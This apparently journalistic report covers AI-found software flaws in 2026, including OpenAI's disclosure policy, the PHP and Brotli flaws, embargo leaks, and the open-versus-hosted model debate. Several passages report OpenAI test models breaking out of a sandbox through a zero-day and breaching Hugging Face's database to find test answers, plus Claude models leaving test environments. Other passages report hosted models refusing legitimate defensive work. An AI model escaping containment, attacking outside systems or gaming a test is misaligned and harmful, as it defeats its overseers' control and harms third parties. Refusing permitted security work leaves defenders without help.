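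OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide who sees such research. But in their joint statement, OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Soghoian told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". One of Reuters' sources complained that Anthropic had lost nearly two months to the pause, when some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones.

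For now, the two companies have restricted access to the findings and are strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Those safeguards don't apply to models that other developers release for anyone to download.

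## How OpenAI reports the flaws its models find

When OpenAI's models find a flaw in somebody else's program, OpenAI needs to tell the program's maintainers, because only they can fix it for everyone. The company has had a written policy for reporting such flaws since 2025. In October 2026 it added a five-stage plan for the most serious ones, based on its experience with two flaws in PHP.

### The written policy

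OpenAI introduced the policy in June 2025, in *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, because it expected coordinated disclosure to become necessary as AI systems grew more capable. The policy covers flaws that OpenAI discovers in open-source or commercial software, whether an AI agent or an engineer finds them or staff come across them while using a product.

A security engineer checks that the report of an AI-found flaw is accurate and tries to reproduce the flaw. If an engineer found the flaw, a second engineer does this. A programme manager then deals with the software's maintainers and keeps the records.

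OpenAI sends the report privately. It usually follows the recipient's reporting procedure, and it prefers a security email address or a private report on GitHub, where many projects keep their code, to a public bug tracker. It generally stays out of bug bounty programmes, in which companies pay people who report flaws, but it expects credit for the flaws it finds. That credit may go to a named person or to an AI agent.

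OpenAI also checks whether it uses the affected software and, if so, alerts its own teams. Most finders would do the same, but this gives OpenAI the earliest warning of any flaw its models discover.

OpenAI keeps the most discretion over publication. It normally waits for the maintainers' consent and, unlike CERT/CC, doesn't set a deadline. This gives a small project time for a difficult repair, but it also lets a slow company delay. OpenAI says it may publish without consent if, for example, attackers are already using the flaw, or the maintainers don't answer or don't take the problem seriously. It may also publish when it considers this essential to protect itself, its users or the public interest. It can go to CISA or a similar agency instead of the maintainers, and a disagreement about severity may be enough reason to go ahead.

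OpenAI decides whether any of these circumstances apply. It also reserves the right to depart from the policy, which it says is not a contract. A maintainer can expect a private, carefully checked report but can't be sure how long it will stay private.

Outside researchers who use OpenAI's models make their own decisions about disclosure, as Calif did with the Java flaw.

### How the PHP flaws came to light

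Some of those researchers work through Patch the Planet, a programme that OpenAI and Trail of Bits launched on 22 June 2026. It gives open-source projects help from security researchers and from models that OpenAI otherwise restricts. The researchers check findings, remove duplicates and prepare fixes before contacting the maintainers. SecurityWeek reported that more than 30 projects had signed up, including the programming languages Python and Go.

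The PHP Foundation, a nonprofit that pays several of PHP's developers, got PHP into the programme, and Calif began an audit. *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026) recounts that Calif then emailed Dusch, who leads the Foundation's security team for the wider PHP ecosystem, to ask for an urgent meeting. Calif had a small working exploit, and once PHP's own security team had seen it, nobody doubted the problem was real. Calif's researchers had found the flaw with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's models, and reported it on 11 August.

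An outside audit in 2024 had alerted PHP's developers to one of the two flaws made public in October, according to Greig (2026) in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*. At the time, nobody knew how to use it for remote code execution, and every possible fix had a drawback. It might break existing programs, give attackers a new way to crash websites, or require changes to many add-ons that other people maintained. The security team worked by consensus and couldn't agree on which drawback to accept, so work on a fix stalled and restarted for months. The Foundation later called this a structural failure, Constantin (2026) reported in *A structural failure*.

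People had found one of these flaws two years before the AI discovery but had underestimated it. This complicates the usual description of the case, such as Sabin's (2026) claim in *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* that the discovery proved AI could find critical flaws "humans missed for decades". The repair became the security developers' top priority in August, once somebody had a working exploit.

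Other teams also found the flaws. OpenAI credits Wiz with independently discovering and reporting both, and Greig adds that OpenAI and Trail of Bits found them during their own audits. Other accounts give OpenAI and Wiz a smaller role. Barnes reports that they contributed further ways to attack the same underlying mistake, while Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, describes them as verifying what Calif had found.

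OpenAI and Trail of Bits run the programme that Calif was working for, so their finds may have drawn on Calif's. Wiz's find is better evidence of rediscovery, in which a second party finds the same flaw independently. The mistakes had been in PHP for more than a decade, yet two companies seem to have worked out how dangerous they were within months of each other. Better AI tools are the obvious explanation for the timing.

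### The five-stage plan

OpenAI published its plan on 21 October, the day the PHP fixes came out. Zorz says the plan grew out of the PHP response, which would explain why the PHP case fits it fairly well.

In the first stage, only the maintainers, the finders and a few technical partners know about the flaw. They confirm it, work out how serious it is, and build and test a fix. OpenAI recommends using the most capable models to look for ways around the fix and for similar mistakes elsewhere.

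Three developers whom the Foundation pays full time did most of this work for PHP. Dusch told Barnes that the same kind of mistake could occur in many parts of PHP's code, and that missing even one would be a problem. On 19 November, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reported more critical flaws, one of which came from an incomplete repair in October.

The second stage gives a head start to organisations that need time to prepare. The maintainers decide who gets one. OpenAI suggests that they consider whether an organisation protects other people, how long it needs, and whether it can keep the flaw secret. Each organisation should get only the information its job requires. A hosting company might need to know only what traces an attack would leave in its logs, while a company that writes protective filters might need a working exploit to test them.

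PHP shows why a head start can be necessary. The project publishes source code, but most people get PHP in ready-to-install form from distributors such as Debian, Ubuntu or Red Hat, and each of these had to prepare its own corrected version. OpenAI and Wiz contacted the large cloud companies where PHP's team didn't know anyone, and Cloudflare and other security companies prepared filters to protect sites whose owners would be slow to update. PHP's team also helped adapt the fix to old versions it no longer supports.

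Governments become involved at the third stage. For PHP, they included the White House's AI task force (the Super Intelligence Force), CISA and agencies abroad. OpenAI and its partners contacted them, so the maintainers may have less control over this stage than over the others. A government can warn companies that would never read a software project's website. But some governments also break into other people's computers, and an unfixed flaw in PHP would be very useful to them.

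In the fourth stage, once the maintainers have settled on a fix and a release date, they tell a wider group of distributors, hosting providers and operators. More people know about the flaw at this point than at any earlier stage, and the PHP flaw leaked before the release.

The rumours began on social media around 19 October. Calif then published a video of its exploit by mistake, and copies kept circulating after it deleted the original. *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026) reported that on 20 October a user of the forum Hacker News posted the flaws' CVE numbers and wrote that both had the maximum severity score of 10. PHP's team put the severity at 9.2 and brought the release forward by a day. The EU's computer emergency team advised organisations that couldn't update immediately to consider taking their PHP applications off the public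 internet.

On the morning of 21 October, more than six hours before the release, a company called Chainguard published software that contained the fix. Like other distributors, Chainguard had received the fix early so that its customers could update as soon as the flaws became public. Attackers could now compare the corrected software with an old copy while everyone else was still waiting for the fix.

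Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, defended the decision by citing reports that exploits were already in circulation. Barnes (2026) disputes those reports in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*. The PHP Foundation had checked several supposed exploits the evening before and found none that worked, and Dusch found that some of the screenshots going around showed attacks on specially modified copies of PHP.

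However, somebody had tried to use the flaws by then. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes an attempt that Amazon recorded four days before the release. Lorenc may therefore have been right about the danger, even if his evidence was poor. But his solution protected Chainguard's customers to the detriment of everybody else's.

The attempt that Amazon recorded took place on 17 October, before the rumours began. Whoever made it had either found a flaw independently or heard about it from someone who was supposed to keep quiet. An independent discovery would mean that secrecy had protected PHP's users for less time than the maintainers thought, while a leak would mean that too many people had already been told.

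Under OpenAI's plan, the people involved would reconsider the date if attackers began using the flaw, it leaked, a public fix revealed it, or slow repairs put users at greater risk. The first three happened to PHP within five days.

The fifth stage begins with the release. PHP's corrected versions came out at 13:40 UTC on 21 October, 71 days after Calif's report. EconoTimes' *PHP’s Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026) notes that a volunteer, Ondřej Surý, prepared installable packages after the date moved. After the release, the plan has the responders publish guidance and keep helping operators install the fix. Operators needed that help. InfoQ reports that they spent the day working out whether they used PHP at all, where to get the new version and how to tell whether it had arrived. Hundreds of websites went offline that day, including some of Wikipedia's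 services.

*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that large-scale exploitation attempts began shortly after the release. But by 30 October, a wave of mass website hacks had largely failed to arrive, according to *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026). The early work with distributors and filter makers probably helped, but it is hard to say how much, since the warnings and the decision to take sites offline would have helped too.

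OpenAI has asked maintainers and operators for advice on questions the plan leaves open: how long the secret period should last, how to balance early notice against the risk of a leak, and how to fix old versions that no longer get updates. It also asks whether governments and operators should be able to use a vulnerability to get back into systems they own or have permission to manage, and repair them.

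In the longer run, OpenAI imagines a service that constantly scans the whole internet and warns the owners of vulnerable systems or repairs the systems itself. Such a service might have fixed the law firm's printer in the Pleat example months earlier. It would also give whoever ran it a way into an enormous number of other people's computers.

### A flaw in Brotli

OpenAI found another flaw without an outside researcher, and it became widely known in October. The flaw, CVE-2026-111497, is in Brotli, a compression library and a real counterpart to Pleat. Many programs include Brotli, such as Node.js and Bun, which run JavaScript on servers. Like the flaw in Java's decoder, this one lets certain compressed data corrupt memory. In some programs, an attacker might use it to run code.

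EconoTimes' *OpenAI Review Finds Brotli Flaw With CVSS v4.0 Score of 9.2* (2026) reports that the Node.js project credited Codex Security, OpenAI's tool for finding flaws in code. The advisory on GitHub rated the flaw critical (9.2), while Node.js rated it high, one level lower. Both ratings may be reasonable, because an attack won't succeed against every program that includes Brotli.

Brotli's code had contained the correction since February, but nobody had labelled it as a security fix, so projects with their own copies of Brotli had little reason to adopt it quickly. The correction was public for about eight months while many programs still had the flaw. Brotli and Node.js released fixes on 21 October, the same day as PHP, and Bun and several other projects published their own updates.

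The new discovery was largely about how much harm an old mistake could do, as with the Java crashes and the 2024 audit of PHP. Crash reports and routine fixes to open-source code are public, so an attacker with a capable model can search them for similar neglected mistakes.

### More reports for the same few people

OpenAI's policy and plan both depend on maintainers, who were already busy. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes a small group of volunteers and contractors with limited time. One of them has to read each report and try to reproduce the problem before the team gives a verdict. In September, Barron (2026) wrote in *Welcoming Daniel Scherzer to the Ecosystem Security Team* that AI tools had brought an influx of reports and proposed changes. Many concerned real weaknesses that were worth fixing but didn't count as vulnerabilities. They took up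 a lot of time, and the Foundation hired a developer for a short period to deal with them.

OpenAI responds that Patch the Planet sends maintainers fewer and better reports. SC Media's *New coalition aims to streamline open source bug fixes* (2026) describes a similar effort called Athena, a group of two dozen companies that merges duplicate reports and sends them to maintainers in batches. By late June it had processed more than 20,000 findings and developed more than 2,000 fixes. Chainguard leads the group, which plans to build corrected versions of the software before the flaws become public. Projects that remember what Chainguard did in October may hesitate to trust it with unpublished flaws.

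Better reports would not have prevented the delay over PHP. The developers had a valid finding in 2024 but got stuck on how to fix it. They needed a few people who knew PHP deeply and someone with the authority to choose a fix. The Foundation says such a case would now reach its leadership much sooner. It also wants the companies that rely on PHP to pay for more of the work. The Foundation benefits from saying so, but it has a good case, because three developers and a volunteer packager handle so much of the repair work on software that runs on roughly 70% of websites.

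### Publicity and early notice

OpenAI sells the kind of model that found these flaws, so it has reason to make the finds sound impressive. Alongside Patch the Planet, it announced a programme that lets security companies build GPT-5.5 into their own products. In October it called the PHP flaws one of the most impactful security issues in recent memory and said that frontier AI had found them before attackers did, according to Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell*. It also wrote that it had led the coalition that dealt with the flaws.

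The flaws were real, whatever OpenAI gained from them. PHP's own team confirmed them, and governments from the United States to Japan told people to update. Publicity also helps after a fix is out, because people install updates they have heard about. But OpenAI's claim that it beat the attackers is less certain than it sounds, given the attempt on 17 October. OpenAI also claims to have led the response, though it acknowledges that PHP's maintainers led the fixes and the release. The clearest damage came from publicity that was too early. The PHP Foundation says Calif's video revealed new details and sped up other people's attempts to build an exploit.

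Another complaint is that early notice favours large companies. Suppose two shops run the same version of PHP. One uses Cloudflare, whose filter can protect it before its owner hears of the flaw. The other runs its own server, and its owner learns of the flaw at the same time as the attackers. OpenAI would reply that the plan favours organisations that protect others, whatever their size, and that comparable organisations should get the same treatment. That is partly fair, since thousands of small sites benefit when a big distributor or hosting company is ready. But a company with a full-time security team will find it much easier to show that it can keep a secret, so small hosting providers may lose customers to it.

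Telling everyone at once would be fairer, but probably worse for the small shop. Its owner would know about the flaw but have no package to install, because the distributors would have just started work on one.

The best argument against long early notice is that flaws are harder to keep secret than they used to be. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises an article by Anil Madhavapeddy, who argues that AI agents can turn small public clues about a flaw into a working exploit. Madhavapeddy wants open-source projects to fix and release faster instead of relying on embargoes. PHP's developers needed ten weeks to prepare, even after they had set aside all other work. Zorz points out that there may not be enough time for this kind of preparation if attackers' AI tools are nearly as capable as the models that find the flaws.

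## The case that attackers with a Chinese open model will find the next one

Calif reported its PHP and Java exploits to the people who could fix the flaws, and OpenAI and Anthropic reported their cryptographic findings to the US government. Someone else who finds a flaw might tell nobody, and commentators on the November disclosure asked whether attackers using a Chinese open model will find the next one.

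Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) raised a similar worry on 3 December, the day after the NSA's warning. He wrote in *AI #197*, an issue of his weekly newsletter, that AI would gain abilities nobody had thought to expect. Some could have "rather terrifying consequences", especially if American companies' closed models didn't have a large lead.

The argument that attackers will get there has five steps:

1. An open-weight model can find whatever a leading model finds today, some months later.
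2. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese.
3. No developer can monitor or cut off someone who runs a downloaded model.
4. Widely used software still contains many serious flaws.
5. An attacker who finds one doesn't report it.

If all five hold, an attacker will eventually use such a model to find a serious flaw, and the software's maintainers may learn of it only from the attacks.

### How soon open models catch up

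In April 2026, people were still forecasting that open models would soon be this good at hacking. Anthropic had just restricted a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations, and warned that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate". The podcast host Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of Mythos. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) quotes both remarks. In June, the Five Eyes countries said in a joint warning about AI and hacking, "The timeline is not years, it is months" (quoted by the German broadcaster DW).

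The forecast has at least partly come true. On 13 June, the Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model whose licence allows almost any use. Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*, reported that it performed in roughly the same range as Anthropic's Claude on targeted bug-finding tasks. Its successor, GLM-5.3, outscored GPT-5.6 Sol, the model Calif used on PHP, in one test of finding known flaws. Lambert is sceptical of the more alarming predictions, but he thinks GLM-5.3 has reached the level of Mythos. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights less than six months after Anthropic announced Mythos.

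Attackers may not need to wait for a better model. Schneier argues in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* that a smaller open model can equal a leading one if it has a better harness. A harness is the software that controls what a model does and how, like the pipelines Calif built for its agents. His example is Aisle, a Czech company that reproduced Mythos's findings with a smaller, cheaper model and a more sophisticated harness.

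However, a flaw is easier to find when you know it exists. Dan Lorenc's account of the PHP affair, quoted in *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026), shows how little information may be enough. On Friday 16 October, one of the original researchers told Lorenc's company, Chainguard, that something was coming in PHP. Chainguard found the same flaw that night, using a leading model and a very simple request. Lorenc calls this an independent discovery, but his team already knew that PHP was worth searching, which an attacker looking for a completely unknown flaw would not know.

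The same caution applies to an experiment with GLM-5.3 in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI. The model built working exploits for six releases of Firefox, at roughly $1,000 each, but it started from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. This is strong evidence that an open model can write exploits, but weaker evidence about whether the model could have found the flaws by itself.

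Nobody knows yet whether open models will catch up with the next generation too. OpenAI and Anthropic found the cryptographic weaknesses with models they haven't released, so an open model that matches every model on sale today might still not be able to repeat that work.

### Why the models are Chinese, and why nobody can recall them

The strongest open-weight models in late 2026 are Chinese because of decisions by a few companies. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their best models on their own computers, while Z.ai publishes its weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Chinese developers were training their open-weight models further for security work, while some American companies were slowing their releases.

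Those decisions could change. In August, Z.ai at first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners, in controlled environments, much as Anthropic had done with Mythos. Unlike Anthropic, Z.ai later published the weights. It could keep its next model private, but it can't withdraw the weights it has already published.

OpenAI had more options when one of its own tests went wrong in July. *会自己找漏洞的AI已经来了* (冷眸, 2026), a Chinese account of the incident, explains that OpenAI was testing how well some prototype models could hack. It had relaxed their safeguards for the test but restricted their internet access. The models found a zero-day in the software that enforced this restriction, used it to get out, and broke into the production database of the model-sharing site Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. OpenAI then deactivated and encrypted the prototypes and limited researchers'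 access to them. Z.ai could not do the same if a criminal group used GLM-5.3 in a similar attack, because the group would be running its own copy of the model.

### How many flaws are left

Nobody disputes that serious flaws remain. OpenAI's cyber model found and patched nearly 1,000 security issues in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the web (Fadilpašić, 2026, *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*). Programmers have been examining that code for decades, and most software gets far less attention. People were already publicly discussing roughly a third of the issues, so an attacker could have learned of those without having to find them.

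Such repairs also leave less for attackers to find. By the time an open model can do what a leading model does today, defenders will have had that model for months. The thief in the Pleat example would be searching code that somebody had already searched with a better tool.

Suppose Pleat has 20 serious flaws, and its maintainers find and fix 15 of them with a leading model. Months later, the thief runs an open-weight model that could have found 10 of the original 20. If the weaker model can find only the easiest flaws, the maintainers have probably fixed all 10, and the thief gets nothing. But if the two models tend to notice different things, about a quarter of the thief's 10 will be among the five flaws the maintainers missed. Any one of those two or three zero-days would be enough for the thief.

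PHP offers some evidence for both possibilities. Several teams found the same two flaws, as one would expect if capable models tend to notice the same things. But PHP's developers had to fix further critical flaws a month later, after many skilled people had been searching the code with some of the best models available. The argument depends on defenders missing something or leaving a program unsearched, not on attackers having better models.

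### Who has found the flaws so far

Almost by definition, an attacker won't report a flaw, so the maintainers can't start on a fix. A spy agency might save the flaw for a few valuable targets, and a criminal might use it on as many servers as possible before anybody notices.

So far, most people known to have found such bugs have been honest. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI #192* on 29 October that most of the important hacks had been done by white hats, who break into systems to make them safer, and red teamers, who do so at the owner's request. Some red teamers had got into Anthropic's Slack, its internal messaging system, through flaws in other companies' software. Mowshowitz thought there hadn't been major damage because these two groups had done most of the important hacking, and that everyone was living on "borrowed time".

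A count of known finds will overstate honest finders' share. Calif wanted people to hear about the Java flaw, but someone who breaks into a bank with a zero-day wants to keep it secret, so the find is counted only if the bank notices the intrusion and works out how it happened. Nobody has publicly explained how the person behind the 17 October attempt on PHP knew about the flaw.

According to Mowshowitz, many participants at a small conference in mid-October predicted that advanced AI would make the internet severely hostile within six to twelve months, or between April and October 2027. Some worried that people would have to assume that an attacker controlled any phone connected to the internet. Lambert is glad that such warnings make a falsifiable prediction. He expects it to be wrong, though he admits he is nervous.

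### Malicious, open and Chinese

The question combines three predictions: that the next finder will be malicious, that the finder's model will be open, and that the model will be Chinese. Any of them can be true without the others.

None of them was true of the break-in at Hugging Face. Willison (2026) recounts that when Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it didn't know which model the attacker had used. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that its own models were responsible. They were American and closed, and nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face. DW reported that Anthropic then checked its records and found three incidents in which a Claude model had left its test environment and breached an outside organisation.

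An attacker can also use a hosted model if they get past its safeguards. A government's hackers might have a private model that no outsider has seen. If China's hackers had one, it would be Chinese but not open.

It can be hard to tell afterwards what kind of model an attacker used. Axios reported that researchers at the security company Dream had found open-source AI agents behind an automated attack on Taiwan's government. An agent includes the software that directs a model, and that software can be open source even when the model is hosted. Open-source agents are therefore evidence, but not proof, that the attacker used an open model.

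The model's Chinese origin matters little to the victim. Anyone can download GLM-5.3, including a teenager in Ohio or a criminal gang in Europe, so an investigator can infer almost nothing from its origin about who is running it. An equally capable open-weight model from an American company would be just as useful to attackers. Shakeel Hashim made a similar point in April in *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer. He argues for keeping an American lead because he worries about anybody who might pick up the weights, and his case doesn't assume that the Chinese government would use its models against America.

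The model's origin matters more to governments. OpenAI and Anthropic reported their cryptographic findings to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose, but it can't expect the same from a company in Beijing.

The three predictions are also less likely to all be true than it may feel. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the next finder will be malicious, a 50% chance that a malicious finder will use an open model, and a 90% chance that such a model will be Chinese. The chance of all three is then 27%. These numbers are only an illustration, but someone who believed them would be quite worried about attackers and still think the next finder probably won't be an attacker with a Chinese open model.

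Even if all five steps are right, they support only the conclusion that attackers with open models will eventually find a serious bug, not that they will find the next one. Calif, Wiz and OpenAI have better models and are searching all the time, so one of them could find it first and report it to the maintainers. Attackers could still find the one after that.

### Using the lead to repair software

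People who accept most of this argument tend to propose fixing as much software as possible before open models catch up. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued for this in August in an essay called *The Defender's Window*. As 冷眸 summarises it, the same abilities that help an attacker find old mistakes can help a defender find them, decide which are urgent, and write and test the repairs. Defenders therefore have to fix decades of neglected flaws before those abilities spread.

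Brockman tried this on his personal website with GPT-5.6 Sol, which anyone could use. The model found 13 problems in about 15 minutes, then spent about an hour making repairs, including removing an outdated piece of shared code and moving the site to another host. Brockman acknowledged that many of the problems were probably harmless by themselves, though an attacker might have combined them. The site was also an easy case because he owned it and nobody else's software depended on it.

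Ten days after the essay, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies published an open letter. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports their warning that organisations had only months to prepare, and that hospitals and water treatment plants were among those at risk. TechInformed's *OpenAI and 150 tech firms sign letter urging wider defensive AI access* lists the principles they agreed on: current security practices won't be enough, more defenders should get AI models that are good at security work, and the response should be coordinated worldwide. They also asked governments to help pay for it. Several of the signatories sell such models or security services, so they would profit from the programme they recommend. Hugging Face, the victim in July, also signed.

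OpenAI and Anthropic used the same reasoning to defend their cryptography research. They wrote in a joint statement that "American labs are not the only research labs", and that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act.

Hashim wants to protect the lead itself. In April he estimated that America had about ten times as much computing power for AI as China, thanks to Nvidia's chips and the export controls on them. He estimated that this gave American models a lead of about seven months. Selling China better chips would shorten that lead. But a longer lead helps only if defenders use it, and most of the people who maintain the web's software don't work for an AI company.

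This is why so many of the proposals involve early access. The developers of the strongest models disagree about how widely to grant it. Anthropic chose a small group of organisations for Mythos. About a week later, OpenAI announced that it would gradually offer a rival model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. A list of large organisations would probably leave out people like Pleat's volunteers, and the wider offer could reach them. But it also gives a thief more chances to pass as one of them.

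## The case that open models help defenders at least as much

In July 2026, Hugging Face investigated a break-in that OpenAI's models had caused during a test. It asked hosted models for help, but their safeguards blocked the requests. It then ran GLM-5.2, Z.ai's open-weight model, on its own servers. Supporters of open models often cite this episode. They accept that attackers will use such models too, but argue that defenders gain at least as much, because defenders are the ones who obey a hosted model's rules.

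### How Hugging Face used GLM-5.2

The intruder had left a log of more than 17,000 actions. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company needed to work out the order of events, which passwords and keys the intruder had touched, and which actions were only decoys. To have a language model read the log, staff had to send it large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code. A filter can't easily distinguish a sender who is studying an attack from one who is carrying it out. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that staff first tried Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

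With GLM-5.2, the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Using the model also kept the log's references to stolen credentials on Hugging Face's own machines.

Hugging Face credits GLM-5.2 only with the analysis. The company's monitoring system, using language models that it didn't name, had already raised the alarm. Some accounts give GLM-5.2 more credit, including *China's Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue* (Shen, 2026), which reported that the model had helped to contain the attack. (Zhipu AI is another name for Z.ai.)

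Hugging Face also wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised other defenders to choose and check a model they can run themselves before they need it.

### Permission, privacy and price

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, was blunter in an interview for Forlini (2026), *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*. He said a company in the middle of an attack can't have tools that flag its account as suspicious or refuse to look at malicious code. Open models "let us do that work without asking anyone's permission". Attackers already use AI agents that ignore all guardrails, so he wants defenders to have the same abilities. He thinks open models are the fastest way to get them to everyone, not just the biggest companies. Delangue's business depends on open models, but it had also just had the problem he described.

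The AI researcher and teacher Andrew Ng discussed the attack in his letter for The Batch, *Kimi K3 Redraws the Open Frontier, Muse Spark 1.1 Undercuts Competitors*. A closed model had carried it out, other closed models had refused to help, and an open one had assisted the defence. Ng would rather make sure that people use models responsibly than try to make the models themselves safe, though he thinks models should still refuse some requests, such as those for clearly criminal acts. He compares a model to a hammer, whose maker can do only so much to prevent harm. He also accuses some leading labs of stoking fear to get rules that would hold back their open-weight competitors.

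But the developer of a hosted model, unlike the maker of a hammer, can watch what customers do with it. The July attack is also weak evidence against hosted models in normal use, because OpenAI had relaxed the safeguards for its test.

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, makes a narrower argument in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (2026). He objects that American developers increasingly limit how much their best models will help people secure software, while Chinese open models seem to have no such limits. Claude Fable 5 wouldn't even proofread his article about the incident, and the service moved him to a less capable model. Willison thinks restrictions meant to make people safer may be making them less safe. He puts much of the blame on the US government's threat of export controls.

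The government had already used those controls. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts that on 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to let any foreigner use Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers. A volunteer who was halfway through searching Pleat's code with Fable 5 would have lost her tool overnight, but she could have carried on with a downloaded model. This is probably the best argument for open models, because even a perfect filter would not have helped her.

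Open models can also be cheap, but the better argument is that competition from them pushes everyone's prices down, as The Batch also argues. The Batch gives average costs per task on a general test of AI abilities: $0.47 for the open model GLM-5.2, $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $2.75 for Claude Fable 5. If a search of Pleat's code took a thousand tasks of that size, it would cost $470, $1,040 or $2,750, a big difference for a project with no budget. But two closed models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna at $0.21 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 at $0.26, matched GLM-5.2's score for less money.

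Getting both the low price and the privacy is harder. A volunteer can rent an open model cheaply from a hosting company, but then her data leaves her computer, as it would with a closed model. To keep the data at home, she needs her own hardware. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each. One reader of Hugging Face's disclosure asked whether small teams without a huge server had any hope. Another replied that GLM-5.2 runs on four of Nvidia's small desktop AI computers. Many companies can afford that, but most volunteers can't.

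### The Open Secure AI Alliance

In late July, Nvidia and other companies formed the Open Secure AI Alliance to build and share open security tools. Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* now lists more than 100 members, including Microsoft, Cloudflare, Mozilla, Hugging Face and Wiz. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic absent from Nvidia-led Open Secure AI Alliance* reported that those three companies had not joined. Nvidia sells the chips that most people use to run AI models, so it profits when more organisations run their own.

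The Alliance acknowledges that people can misuse open models and remove their guardrails. It replies that closed models carry such risks too, and that keeping weights private doesn't stop a determined attacker. It wants defenders to have both kinds, so that they don't all depend on a few providers. It also asks governments to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities", and to avoid blanket restrictions. The Linux Foundation, which supports many open-source projects, gave similar reasons for joining the Alliance. It argued in *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) that open tools let defenders see and control more of what their AI systems do.

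### Searching for flaws before attackers do

GLM-5.2 helped Hugging Face understand an attack after it happened. Finding the next serious flaw before an attacker does is a different job that requires searching the code.

The Alliance's members are working on that job too. Microsoft's MDASH, for example, directs several specialised AI agents that look for bugs, debate whether they are real, and try to prove that someone could exploit them. But people used OpenAI's hosted models to help find the PHP, Java and Brotli flaws, and the models' safeguards evidently didn't stop them.

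Privacy also matters less for shared software than for a company's own code. Brotli, PHP and OpenJDK are open source, so researchers can send the code to a hosted model without revealing anything. If a bank's rules forbid sending out the code of its login system, the bank could use an open model to search that code on its own computers. But any flaw it found would probably affect only that bank.

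Maintainers of shared software need to keep a flaw private until they've fixed it, so Pleat's maintainers might reasonably prefer to test their repair with a model on their own machine.

The best use of open models in the search for bugs may be to find the flaws an attacker would find. If Pleat's maintainers expect thieves to use GLM-5.3, they can run it on each new version before release. They would find most of the easy flaws before thieves have the code, though a patient thief could find more by running the model for longer or directing it better. How much an attacker could still find depends partly on how good open models are compared with the best hosted ones.

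### Verified access for defenders

Developers of hosted models can reduce refusals without publishing any weights. After the July incident, OpenAI (2026) added Hugging Face to Trusted Access for Cyber, its programme for giving approved defenders more help with security work, and urged other defenders to apply.

Verified access is a good answer to the complaint about refusals, provided the defender applies in time. Hugging Face's advice to have an open model ready before an attack applies equally to verified access. But approval from one developer doesn't carry over to another. Hugging Face had asked Anthropic's models for help, so a place in OpenAI's programme would have helped only if it had switched to OpenAI's models.

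Verified access also does not resolve the other objections. The developer still receives the attack logs, and a government can still cut off the service, as happened in June. A volunteer who contributes to Pleat under a pseudonym may be unwilling or unable to prove who she is, but the identity check that excludes her will also exclude some thieves.

### The American dispute over Chinese models

Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes four attempts American officials made in 2025 to restrict Chinese open models. The Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese developers on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, and separately drafted supply-chain rules aimed at their models. The NSA and the White House's cyber office considered a public warning. The White House considered an order that would let American companies host Chinese models only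 if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who worried about stifling innovation stopped all four.

Moonshot revived the argument on 16 July 2026 when it released Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models at a lower price. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, 25 companies signed an open letter shortly afterwards against "premature restrictions" on open-weight models. OpenAI and Google signed it, although neither had joined the Alliance. Anthropic didn't sign, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote that the company had never advocated a ban.

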